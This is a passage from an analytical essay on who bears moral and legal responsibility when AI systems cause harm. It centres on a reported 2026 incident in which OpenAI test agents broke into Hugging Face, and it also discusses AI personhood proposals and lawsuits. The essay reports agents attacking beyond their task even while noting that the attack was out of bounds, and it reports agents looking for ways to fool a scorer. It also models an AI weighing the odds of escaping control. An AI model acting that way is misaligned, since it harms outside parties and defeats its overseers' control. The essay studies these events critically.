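A careful company may also make its rivals safer, through what Amodei calls a "race to the top". When a job candidate chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates do this, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long and mostly critical essay, accepts that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices, and that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing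 policy. A company can influence rivals and policymakers only if they need to listen to it.

### What the defence can justify

The argument from replacement depends on how rivals respond. Suppose a careful company's system would have a 5% chance of escaping for good, and its rival's a 10% chance. If the careful company quits, the rival builds its system first and the risk is 10%. If the careful company stays and has an even chance of being first, the risk is 7.5%. But the rival may take less care because it has competition. If this pushes the risk from the rival's system above 15%, the overall risk exceeds 10%, which is higher than if the careful company had quit.

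According to Häggström, DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for everyone's benefit, OpenAI's founders did not trust DeepMind, and the founders of both Anthropic and xAI did not trust OpenAI. On this account, founders who feared careless rivals added to the competition by starting their own companies. Benton argues that competition makes every leading company spend too little on safety. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but believes that Anthropic's record supports its strategy.

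Other critics think the defence would fail even if the company did lower the risk. A hired killer can't excuse a murder by saying that the client would have hired someone else. That comparison is unfair to a company that really does lower the risk, but Williams gave a closer one. He imagined George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons but is offered a job in a weapons laboratory. If George refuses, a more zealous chemist will take the job. Williams thought it was far from obvious that George should accept, because people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves, as opposed to what others do after they refuse.

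Williams has a point about private career decisions, but it is less persuasive when strangers' lives depend on the choice, since they might reasonably prefer a George who takes the job and works slowly. But they would want to know that he was working slowly. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That promise is more credible if outsiders can check the evidence, so he has reason to give independent evaluators access, as he has begun to do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. CA23 doubts that Anthropic will have even a month's lead to spend on safety when it matters most.

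At best, then, the defence justifies working at the frontier for as long as a company's presence there makes the world safer. It doesn't justify every risk the company takes. The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives answered a warning about poor monitoring by saying tests had to go ahead quickly. Competition may explain that answer, but running the monitors would not have put a less careful rival in the lead. A company that says its rivals leave it no choice also has a strong reason to support rules that bind every company, as Amodei now does.

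### The problem of many hands

Even if building a dangerous system is wrong, it may be hard to say who is to blame, because thousands of people work on a leading model. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), writing about government decisions. He wanted to judge each official by what that person had contributed, knew and could have done. He did not want to blame whoever was at the top, who might have had little to do with the decision, or the whole organisation, which would excuse every individual.

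*The Problem of Many Hands* (van de Poel et al., 2012) defines the problem as a morally troubling gap in how a group distributes responsibility, and adds that whether a gap is troubling depends on the purpose of holding people responsible. A gap may be acceptable if the purpose is to punish fairly, because perhaps nobody did anything very bad, but if the purpose is to prevent harm, a gap means that nobody had the job of stopping it. One OpenAI team saw the agents' message board in late May, but the leaders repairing the package service in July apparently did not know of it, which is a serious failure even if everyone involved has an excuse.

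### Putting a number on responsibility

*Responsibility and Blame*, by the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern (2004), proposes a way to measure how responsible each party is for an outcome. Under the obvious test, a party is responsible only if acting differently would have changed the outcome. By that test, nobody is responsible for the result of an 11–0 vote, because no single vote made a difference.

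Chockler and Halpern therefore count the fewest other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on a given party. If that number is k, the party's degree of responsibility is 1/(k+1). In the 11–0 vote, five other voters would have to switch sides to make it 6–5, when each remaining supporter's vote would be decisive. So k is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the vote had been 6–5, k would have been 0 and each of the six winners would have had a degree of 1.

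Now suppose a laboratory has three safeguards, each run by a different team and each able to stop an escape alone: a network block, an automatic shutdown and a list of permitted programs. All three fail and the system escapes. If any one of them had worked, the system would not have escaped, so k is 0 for each team and each has a degree of 1, even though two other teams also failed. The degrees add up to 3, so they are not shares of a fixed amount of blame.

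If all three safeguards had worked, containment would have depended on any one of them only if the other two had failed, so each team's degree of responsibility for the success would have been 1/3. Redundancy therefore reduces each team's credit for containment without reducing its responsibility for an escape.

The calculation changes if safeguards work only in combination. An alarm is useless unless somebody responds to it. If a laboratory leaves its alarm off, and its staff would have ignored the alarm anyway, fixing either problem alone would not have prevented the escape, so k is 1 and each failure has a degree of 1/2. The Hugging Face break-in may have been partly like this. OpenAI's monitors were not running on the test, and when a different security tool raised an alert in late June, staff advised that the test could continue.

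Chockler and Halpern measure blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a party expected to have, given its beliefs beforehand. Suppose each of the three teams neglects its safeguard because it believes there is only a 1% chance that both of the others will fail. If all three safeguards then fail and the system escapes, each team's degree of blame is only 0.01, which is a numerical example of the problem of many hands. One could object that the teams should have checked whether the others were doing their jobs, but the calculation does not determine which beliefs were reasonable.

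The number also doesn't reflect whose job it was to prevent the harm, what prevention would have cost, or whether anyone meant to cause it. If the agents could not have found another way in, a user who carelessly left a Hugging Face password online might have a degree of 1 for the attack, the same as an executive who refused to pay for monitoring. The results also depend on how an investigator divides up the events, since five people who always vote together could count as five changes or as one. The formula is useful for answering the excuse that others failed too, but it can't replace a judgement about what each party was obliged to do.

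### Executives, staff, investors, users and governments

Executives bear the most responsibility, because they can delay a release, pay for safeguards and decide which warnings reach them. They sometimes talk as though they had no control over events. Häggström quotes Altman as saying in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible". By the autumn of 2026, Altman was telling the UN Security Council, "We have a choice in front of us." In an open letter, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2026) reports this remark and replies that the heads of the big laboratories do not act as if they believe it.

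Employees have less power, but some know things that nobody outside the company does. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity before the decade is over, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He left two months before his shares in the company would have vested, which makes it harder to dismiss the warning as marketing (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). The post got more than 115 million views in about a day. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge in public attention to AI risk, partly because company heads were themselves calling for a slowdown.

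But Fortune (2026) complained that Coxon had offered no documents, specific examples or new proposal. A general warning is useful because the public learns that insiders are afraid. But people can't hold a particular executive to account without also knowing what that executive knew and decided. The two OpenAI employees who reportedly emailed their bosses about monitoring may have done more than Coxon to establish who was at fault, though they did less to raise public awareness.

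Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and stayed at the company. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning that Anthropic doesn't know how to make such a system reliably do what people intend. He later clarified that he considers today's models low risk and is worried about much more capable ones (The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*). The writer Cal Newport found such replies from current staff more shocking than the resignation itself.

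Hubinger's job is to reduce the risk, and the company would still be building the models if he left, so working there while giving those odds is less damning than it sounds. His position is defensible if his work reduces the risk of catastrophe by more than it adds to that risk by helping Anthropic go faster. His candour also counts in his favour, since people who bear a risk are entitled to know about it, but publishing the estimate is not enough to fulfil his duty. If he concluded that his team's work mainly reassured customers and regulators, he would have a strong reason to leave or to refuse some of it.

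Bengio thinks that point has already come. In October he called on employees who put safety first to leave the leading companies. He accepts that there are real reasons to stay, such as access to information and resources the public lacks. But he argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the claims that the United States must get ahead of China and that each American company must beat the others. He also admits that for years he played down the dangers of his own research because he wanted to continue it, and suspects others are doing the same.

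If the most cautious people follow his advice and leave, the remaining staff will be less cautious on average, and fewer of them may raise the alarm when an agent does something strange. Bengio also runs a nonprofit, LawZero, which is recruiting and could benefit from the advice, though it also gives departing staff somewhere to go. Benton left Anthropic for METR, which can examine companies from outside. The case for leaving is strongest for people who make models more capable, because their work adds directly to the danger, and weaker for someone who can stop an unsafe test.

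One resignation rarely changes what a company does, since the company can usually hire a replacement. Employees have more influence when they act together. In July 2026, more than 1,100 people at leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist among them. Some signatories had the power to slow their own companies, so they could do more than sign a letter.

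Investors supply the money and collect the profits, but they often have no say over a particular test. A large shareholder with a seat on the board can ask about safeguards and vote against managers who neglect them, while someone whose pension fund holds a few shares can do very little. When Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, the investor Azeem Azhar said that the risk of extinction had better appear in its filing (SiliconANGLE). If the filing does disclose that risk, shareholders will find it hard to claim later that they didn't know about it.

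Individual users share less of the blame for a developer's dangerous system, because hardly any of them could have prevented it. They are more responsible for what they ask an agent to do. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which participants could earn more money by lying about the roll of a die. About 95% were honest when they reported the roll themselves, but fewer than one in five were when they only had to set a machine's goal somewhere between accuracy and profit. Vague instructions let people benefit from cheating without asking for it, so a user who tells an agent to get results and avoids asking how has weak grounds for blaming its developer.

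Only governments can bind all the competitors at once, so the argument from replacement strengthens their duty. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) bases a duty to regulate AI on the right to life, which human rights treaties oblige states to protect. In October 2026, 400 scientists asked governments for an international AI regulator and wanted companies to disclose AI breaches (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). A government that ignores such requests shares the blame for what follows. Companies' duties are no weaker as a result, because developers can take precautions without waiting for a law, and Bengio doubts that sufficient regulation will arrive in time.

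### Where people actually put the blame

The public may not divide blame in any of these ways. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two early experiments with 200 participants each. They used 100 real cases from Florida in which software had scored defendants' risk of reoffending or failing to appear in court. In one experiment a human or an AI advised the judge on bail, and in the other a human or an AI made the decision. Participants read about decisions to grant or deny bail and rated how far they agreed, for example, that the decision-maker should be blamed or should compensate those harmed.

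Participants blamed the AI about as much as a human who had done the same job and held it equally liable, even though software has no money to pay compensation. They expected both to justify their decisions. But they gave the humans considerably more responsibility for the task, such as a duty to see that the defendant's rights were protected. People apparently did not think a machine must have a duty before they can blame it. The experiments predate modern AI agents. They also compared a machine with a human in the same role, so they do not show how people would divide blame between a machine and the company behind it.

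When a human and a machine share control and both make mistakes, people may blame the human more. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared the driving and one could override the other. If only one made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. If both made errors, they blamed the machine less. The researchers worried that the public would therefore underreact to faults in automated cars.

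The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had found something similar in real accidents. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that blame often falls on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over what the system did. The title compares this operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's cases, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company that made it.

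One of her cases is the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but the operators thought it had closed because of a control panel light that showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Many accounts nevertheless blame operator error. Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in a confusing situation that automation had given them little practice in handling. They made serious mistakes, but designers and managers had helped make those mistakes likely.

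At OpenAI, the most likely candidates for this role are the on-call staff who advised on 27 June that the test did not need to stop. Their advice was bad, and they knew enough to have given better. But they had not chosen to run the test without monitors, and they may not have been free to halt an important project on their own. Before blaming them, an investigator should find out what would have happened to them if they had advised stopping.

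## Could the AI system itself be held responsible?

The people in the bail experiments who blamed software about as much as a human may have been mistaken. Whether an AI system can deserve blame depends on its capabilities. Deciding whether the law should treat it as a person, meaning something that can hold legal rights and duties, is a more practical matter. Companies already count as legal persons, so legislators could add AI systems without believing that any machine deserved blame.

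### What deserving blame would take

Philosophers disagree about what something must be able to do to count as a moral agent. *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem* (Arvan, 2022) sets out a range of views. On the least demanding, a moral agent only needs to be able to follow moral rules, even if out of fear of punishment. On the most demanding, which comes from Kant, it must be able to set aside its desires and do something because it is right. To deserve blame, an AI system would also have to meet the usual control and knowledge conditions.

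OpenAI's agents arguably pass the weakest test. A few refused to join the attack on Hugging Face, which shows that they were able to follow the rule against it. Others wrote that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway. That would be damning in a person because it would show that he knew better, but a language model may simply have learned to write about rules without learning to follow them. In the British test, Claude Mythos 5 often called attacking harmful and still attacked, which supports this reading. Responding to moral reasons requires both recognising them and changing one's conduct because of them, and the model was much better at recognising them.

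Some philosophers think that only a conscious being can deserve blame. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, disagrees, partly because people blame companies for polluting rivers although nobody thinks a company is conscious. Courtenage is right about how people behave, but companies, unlike AI systems, have conscious members. The philosopher Stephanie Collins, whom Courtenage cites, thinks companies can be responsible only because some of those members can be aware of doing wrong.

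### Why a designed machine may resemble a manipulated person

Suppose someone secretly plants in a man the desire to ruin his neighbour. The man then does exactly what he wants, but whoever planted the desire is to blame. Courtenage argues that every machine is in this man's position. Its designers give it a goal and a way of choosing how to reach it, because otherwise they could not rely on the machine to do its job. The machine may have many options, but it did not form the values it uses to choose between them.

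Companies have designers too, since their founders give them purposes and procedures. Courtenage thinks companies can still be to blame because their human members have wills of their own. A board can adopt an environmental policy because its directors care about the environment, even if the founders did not. Engineers can also change a machine's goals, but they are not part of the machine.

Courtenage argues that making some choices at random does not make a machine freer, because its designers decided that it should obey the random result. Being able to rewrite its own code does not help either, since the machine would judge every change by standards that came from the original design. But if this last argument excuses the machine, it also excuses every person from blame, because people re-examine their values with minds shaped by genes and an upbringing they did not choose.

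Courtenage answers that influence comes in degrees. Teachers and parents influence people without controlling them, and a sufficiently abstract design might leave a machine with similar freedom. He imagines a robot whose makers tell it only to make people happy by being happy itself, and leave it to learn how. Such a machine could conceivably be responsible for what it does, though Courtenage doesn't say where the threshold lies or claim that artificial general intelligence would pass it.

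General AI agents may seem closer to this robot than to a lift, because their developers specify less of what they do. Nobody at OpenAI planted a desire to attack Hugging Face, and training that accidentally encourages bad behaviour is not manipulation. But a system can lack freedom even if nobody intended its goals, just as a gentle man made violent by a brain tumour may still have an excuse though nobody manipulated him. It is more useful to ask whether an abstractly designed machine can assess the goals its training produced and give them up for good reasons. One agent objected to the attack but joined in after another agent posted "GO", which is weak evidence that it could do this.

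Even if a machine could be to blame, its makers would be no less to blame, just as a gang leader who recruits a thief is not made innocent by the thief's guilt. If Courtenage is right that the machine is never to blame, investigators should look at its designers, but they still need to show that the designers were at fault. Unlike the man who planted the desire, who meant to harm the neighbour, OpenAI's staff did not mean to harm Hugging Face, so the case against them rests on recklessness or negligence.

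Blame can also serve purposes other than giving people what they deserve. Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, lists several, including discouraging bad conduct, teaching people to notice moral reasons, and protesting against a wrong. Retraining a model might discourage bad conduct, but other purposes require more. On some accounts, blame is a message that should produce remorse, and a chatbot's apology is poor evidence of remorse. Gogoshin assumes that AI systems cannot deserve blame but thinks little is lost as a result, because the people behind the AI make the moral decisions that matter most.

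### A legal person that a court can arrest

No AI system is yet a legal person, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). But courts and legislators have given this status to other things, including temples in India and a river in New Zealand (Chesterman, *From Slaves to Synths?*, 2026). In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause.

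The most developed case for doing something similar is *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto. It treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately. An AI system could have a duty to pay for damage without a right to vote, and nobody would have to settle whether it is conscious.

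Leibo and colleagues are mainly concerned with agents that have no owner. Suppose a man sets up an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, and then he dies. The agent keeps running for years and eventually harms someone, who has nobody to sue. Leibo and colleagues compare the agent to a ship whose owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. Maritime law lets a court arrest the ship itself and, if the owner doesn't appear and pay, sell it to satisfy the claim.

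An AI agent can't be physically seized the way a ship can, so Leibo and colleagues propose requiring agents to register before they do business. A registrar might check their code and demand a deposit. If an agent caused harm, a court could take the deposit or revoke the registration. Other proposed sanctions include cutting the agent off from communication networks or making it pay for computing power. The companies that supply the underlying models would refuse to serve agents without valid credentials.

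A punished agent might copy itself and register again under a new name, much as the owners of a failed business sometimes start a "phoenix company" to escape its debts. Registrars would therefore need to record which agent created which, and might put new agents on probation.

Leibo and colleagues consider the simpler rule of requiring every agent to have a human or corporate sponsor, but reject it as insufficient because sponsors can die, hide, or argue that they did not control the agent's decision. These difficulties are real, but not all of them call for a new kind of person. A dead owner's property normally passes to somebody, and a law could hold sponsors liable whether or not they controlled the decision. The comparison with ships also has a weakness. Arresting a ship works partly because its owner will pay to get it back. An ownerless agent has no owner to pay, and it may have copies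 elsewhere.

### Companies owned by people and run by AI

Chesterman thinks AI systems differ from companies in a way that matters for accountability. Companies are groups of people, so investigators can ultimately trace a company's decisions to human beings, whereas an AI system's decisions may be opaque even to its makers.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which AI systems would run but identifiable people would own. Every legally valid act by the company would carry its digital certificate. The AI manager could give agents limited permissions, such as reading emails but not sending money, or spending up to $100. Anyone harmed by an act could trace it to the owners, who might be liable if they could reasonably have prevented it.

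Arbel and colleagues think liability for owners is not enough. If a Walmart employee went on a killing spree, it would be absurd if the law could punish only Walmart, because the employee is in the best position to prevent the killings. They think the law will similarly need to act on AI systems directly, since owners cannot watch everything their systems do.

To hold an AI system responsible, the law has to work out what counts as one system. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, so punishing Anna will never deter Betty. This confusion could be routine with AI systems. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on the same model, and a few other agents refused. Penalizing the model would also penalize the agents that refused, while penalizing a single agent would be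 pointless once its run had ended.

The A-corp is supposed to solve this through property. An AI manager needs money and computing power for almost any goal, so it has reason to share control only with systems that have the same goal. Badly run A-corps would go bankrupt. The survivors would each act like a single agent with something to lose, and lawsuits would give them a reason to be careful. The idea is ingenious, but it is a prediction about a market that does not exist yet. For Courtenage, a company can deserve blame because its human members take part in its decisions. An A-corp would make its decisions without human members, so it might owe damages without ever being to blame.

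The rights that come with legal personhood can also expand over time. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) notes that the US Supreme Court affirmed in 2010 that free-speech rights apply to corporations, and in 2014 gave privately held ones a right to religious freedom. Even if Leibo and colleagues are right that legislators can assign duties without rights, courts might later add the rights.

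### Who benefits when the machine is liable

Making an AI system a legal person could protect its maker from liability if the system has no money. Chesterman, citing a 2017 paper by Bryson, Diamantis and Grant, gives the example of a self-driving car that is a legal person. The manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to seek compensation from the car, which owns nothing.

Proponents can answer by proposing that the machine be required to hold money. Leibo and colleagues borrow an idea from Roman law, which let a slave do business using a separate fund and limited the owner's liability to the amount in it. An AI agent might need registered capital or insurance. But the limit would also protect the owner from any liability above it. If an agent with $5 million in capital caused a loss like Knight Capital's $460 million, and only the agent were liable, the victims would bear $455 million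 of the loss. Human owners can run out of money too, but legislators could require them to carry insurance without making the agent a legal person.

Another objection is that punishing a machine is pointless. Sparrow thought punishment requires a capacity to suffer, but courts fine companies, which cannot suffer, and the fines can still change what companies do. Arbel and colleagues argue that AI agents will respond in the same way, even if they feel no fear or disappointment, because they adapt to costs when pursuing their goals.

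The Hugging Face break-in partly supports them. The penalty that OpenAI's agents expected for cheating affected their behaviour, but it led most of the attackers to look for ways to fool the scorer. Penalties can therefore influence AI agents and still make matters worse if hiding an offence is easier than avoiding it.

Leibo and colleagues also suggest that punishing a machine could satisfy people's desire for justice. This might reduce the public anger that worries Danaher, but it would do so by giving people a scapegoat. A company could delete a model it had already planned to retire and present this as punishment.

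Pope Leo XIV objected to AI personhood at a Vatican meeting with AI researchers on 30 October 2026. He warned that it "risks obscuring human responsibility" and would leave victims facing "a faceless entity", according to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. He also called for independent oversight and remedies for harm, according to Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026). His warning applies most strongly to proposals that make the machine liable in place of its maker, and less strongly to A-corps, whose owners must be identifiable even though their managers would be faceless.

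Chesterman concludes that most legal systems could make AI systems legal persons but that none should do so at present. He lists the option of letting AI systems act for people in limited areas, such as trading, but never in their own name. This seems better than personhood while nearly every harmful system still has a developer or owner whom victims can find. The case for personhood would be stronger if AI agents without owners became common.

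### What personhood could do about a system beyond control

Legal personhood could be most useful before an AI system escapes, by giving it less reason to try. Suppose that a system can achieve 100 units of its goal by running a lawful business. Escaping would achieve 1,000 units, but a failed attempt would achieve none. Trying to escape then has the higher expected value whenever the chance of success is above 10%. If the lawful business were worth 200 units, the threshold would rise to 20%. Arbel and colleagues similarly argue that AI systems that can prosper within the law have less to gain by going rogue. This could restrain a system that would probably fail to escape, but it would do little to restrain the more dangerous kind that would probably succeed.

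The law has far fewer ways to control an AI system after it escapes. Chesterman points out that licences, liability and sanctions all assume that the state can compel obedience, and a superintelligence might evade or manipulate anyone who tried to control it. Leibo and colleagues would treat a disobedient agent like a medieval outlaw, with no legal protection and nobody willing to deal with it. That might stop an agent that rents its servers and pays its bills, but an agent that uses stolen computing power and passwords does not need a registration, and seizing its deposit would not hinder it.

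If an AI system escapes only temporarily, people might still be able to freeze its accounts or shut down its servers. These measures work because they stop the system, and a hosting company can switch off a program without suing it first. If nobody can ever regain control, a court could still declare the system guilty. Survivors might value that as a protest, but the verdict would neither compensate them nor protect anyone.

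If an AI system escapes, the parts of these proposals most likely to keep working are those that apply to people and companies. Arbel and colleagues would require businesses to check an AI agent's credentials before dealing with it, and might make those that fail to check jointly liable for the harm. These rules are more likely to work because a company that rents out servers has money, an address and a reason to obey the law, even if the agent using them has none of these.

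## Who is legally answerable today?

Victims of an escaped AI system can already sue the company behind it, even though the law doesn't treat the system as a person. But existing claims are designed for harm caused by a person's actions or a faulty product, and an agent that finds its own way to do a task fits neither very well. The Hugging Face break-in is leading to the first real tests of these claims. Two lawsuits in California are about the break-in itself, and in two broader cases the plaintiffs are asking judges to restrict the development of new models. News reports up to mid-November 2026 mention no ruling in any of the four, so anyone judging their prospects has to rely on statutes and older cases.

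### Computer-crime law

A person who deliberately did what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face would have committed a crime. The main US federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. California's equivalent covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission accesses or causes to be accessed" a computer. The word "causes" helps a plaintiff, since a company can cause a break-in that no employee carries out, but it would be hard to prove that the company did so "knowingly".

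Criminal liability for a runaway program can depend on what its maker intended, as an early case shows. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. He wanted it to spread quietly, but he misjudged how fast it would copy itself, and it crashed thousands of machines. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991. Prosecutors had to prove that he meant to enter other people's computers without authorisation, but not that he meant to damage them. Losing control of a program is therefore no excuse for someone who released it to break in. By contrast, OpenAI's staff asked their agents to break into targets inside a test, and there is no evidence that anyone wanted them to enter Hugging Face.

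Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, is trying to get round this in its suit against OpenAI by alleging that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Actual knowledge of the attack looks hard to prove. Staff knew by 27 June that agents were moving through OpenAI's own network, but nobody has shown that they connected the agents with Hugging Face before 20 July.

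Wilful blindness is more promising but still hard to prove. Under a test that the US Supreme Court set out in a 2011 patent case, a person must believe that something is very probably true and deliberately avoid finding out. Leaving the monitors off would qualify if somebody did it to avoid seeing what the agents were doing. If managers left them off because they were in a hurry, that would be carelessness or perhaps recklessness, and neither is enough. The warning emails that the New York Times reported could therefore matter more in court than anything the agents wrote.

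LASST also alleges that the agents themselves acted knowingly. There is plenty of evidence for this, since many of them wrote that the attack was outside their task. But a court would have to attribute their knowledge to OpenAI, as it would attribute an employee's knowledge to an employer. It is awkward to attribute knowledge to agents while treating them as tools when deciding who is liable. LASST could argue more modestly that OpenAI had the agents' reasoning in its own records, but that wouldn't prove anyone at the company had read it.

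Even a plaintiff who could prove knowledge might not be entitled to sue. California's computer-crime law gives a claim for damages to the owner or lessee of the computer, here Hugging Face, which has three years to sue. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that his group sued because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", had not.

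### Negligence

In a negligence claim, the plaintiff has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused a reasonably foreseeable harm of a kind the law compensates. The plaintiff does not have to prove that the defendant knew of the danger.

Carelessness would be the easier part of a case against OpenAI to prove, because of the decision to continue the test after 27 June and the restart on 7 July. OpenAI has also supplied evidence on causation, by estimating that its later monitoring would have raised an alert more than a day before the break-in. Its lawyers could reply that an alert might not have stopped anything, because staff received one in late June and advised carrying on, but that argument would rely on another failure by OpenAI.

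Foreseeability would be more contested. OpenAI called the attack "unprecedented", and no earlier attack had involved so many agents working together. But courts usually ask only whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, and OpenAI had already received several warnings. A developer that had received no warnings before its system escaped would have a much better defence.

The type of loss may be the harder problem. In 2015 a gas storage site near Los Angeles began leaking, and thousands of residents moved out for months. Local businesses lost customers and sued the gas company. In 2019 the California Supreme Court held that they could not recover purely financial losses in negligence, partly because such losses can spread almost without limit. An escaped AI system could easily cause losses of this kind. A court might block a negligence claim by the imagined brokerage that lost $460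 million when a rival's agent cancelled its orders, although someone the agent had physically injured could sue. Hugging Face's clean-up costs might also count as purely financial, unless a court treated tampering with its servers as property damage.

OpenAI could also ask a court to reduce any award because others were at fault. Users had left passwords exposed, and Hugging Face's systems had flaws. California courts divide responsibility for damages among everyone whose carelessness contributed, so these facts might lower OpenAI's share without removing it.

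### Product liability for a model that nobody sold

Strict product liability requires a victim to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused an injury, but not that the maker was careless. The California Supreme Court established this rule for makers who place a product on the market in a 1963 case about a power tool that threw a piece of wood at its user's head.

OpenAI never intended to release the research model that ran most of the agents, so this rule fits it badly. GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran the rest, is on sale, but the agents in the test ran without the filters that protect customers. A plaintiff would struggle to show that the commercial product is defective by pointing to harm an unfiltered version did in a laboratory.

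Some courts also doubt that software is a product. But in 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead where they concerned the design of its app. Florida's attorney general is now suing over ChatGPT, and strict liability is among the suit's ten counts, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). ChatGPT does meet the condition of being on the market.

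The strictest ordinary liability rule applies to models that a company sells, usually with safeguards, but may not apply to more powerful models that it tests with the safeguards off, which is an odd result for loss of control. Courts developed the rule for buyers and bystanders hurt by goods in circulation, and until recently a product still in the laboratory could rarely hurt anyone outside it.

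### Is an AI agent an agent in law?

In law, an agent is someone who acts on another's behalf. An employer generally has to pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was not careless. If this rule covered AI agents, Hugging Face could base a claim against OpenAI on the actions of the 700 agents that took part, without showing that a manager at OpenAI was careless.

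But the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American case law, treats only persons as agents and treats a computer program as an instrument. Someone who uses an instrument answers for their own conduct in using it, so the question is again what OpenAI's staff knew and how careful they were.

A judge could extend the employment rule by analogy, and would then have to decide whether the attack fell within the agents' work. Employers often escape liability when an employee is on private business. The agents' notes that the attack was out of bounds would help OpenAI. Yet an employer can be liable for acts it has forbidden, such as a bouncer hitting a customer while throwing him out. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to get a better score on OpenAI's test, so they resemble the bouncer more than an employee on private business.

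Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discount after his trip. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this in 2024 and made the airline pay. The case was easy because the chatbot was doing its job, answering customers on the airline's own website. It does not settle who is legally answerable when an AI agent abandons the job it was given.

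### California's ban on blaming the machine

California legislators addressed Air Canada's argument directly in Assembly Bill 316, which added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. The section took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. It says "it shall not be a defense" that the system "autonomously caused the harm".

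If a company's AI agent deletes a hospital's records and the hospital sues, the company can no longer argue that the agent is to blame instead because it made the decision. This rules out a legal version of Matthias's argument about learning machines.

The section does not make the company liable, however. The hospital still has to prove every part of its claim, and the section expressly leaves the company free to present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault:

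- **Causation:** the company may argue that the agent did not delete the records, or that they would have been lost anyway because a disk was failing.
- **Fault:** if the claim is for negligence, the hospital must still show that the company was careless. The company may answer that it tested the agent properly and limited its access. The section does not create strict liability.
- **Foreseeability:** the company may argue that no reasonable developer could have expected this kind of harm.
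- **Other people's fault:** the company may argue that the hospital ignored instructions to keep backups.

A defendant may not argue that the agent acted by itself, but may argue that no reasonable developer could have foreseen what it did. These arguments can sound very similar. Judges will have to separate them, and a skilled lawyer will try to present the agent's independence to a jury as evidence that its behavior was unpredictable. The ban therefore matters most where the harm was foreseeable and the defendant has little defense except the agent's autonomy.

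LASST relies on this section against OpenAI, but its case still has two difficulties. First, LASST has to prove knowledge, so OpenAI can accept that the agents' autonomy is no defence and still deny that it knowingly caused the break-in. Second, the section concerns harm "to the plaintiff", but the agents broke into Hugging Face, and LASST's own injury is the staff time it spent responding. OpenAI could argue that the section was not written for a plaintiff whose injury is so indirect.

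### The lawsuits

All four cases ask a court to change how companies develop AI, and none depends on Hugging Face taking part.

| Case | Main claims | What the plaintiff wants | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASST v. OpenAI, 29 September 2026 | Unlawful and unfair business practices, based partly on California's computer-crime law | Injunctions and legal fees, but no damages | OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit"; no reported ruling |
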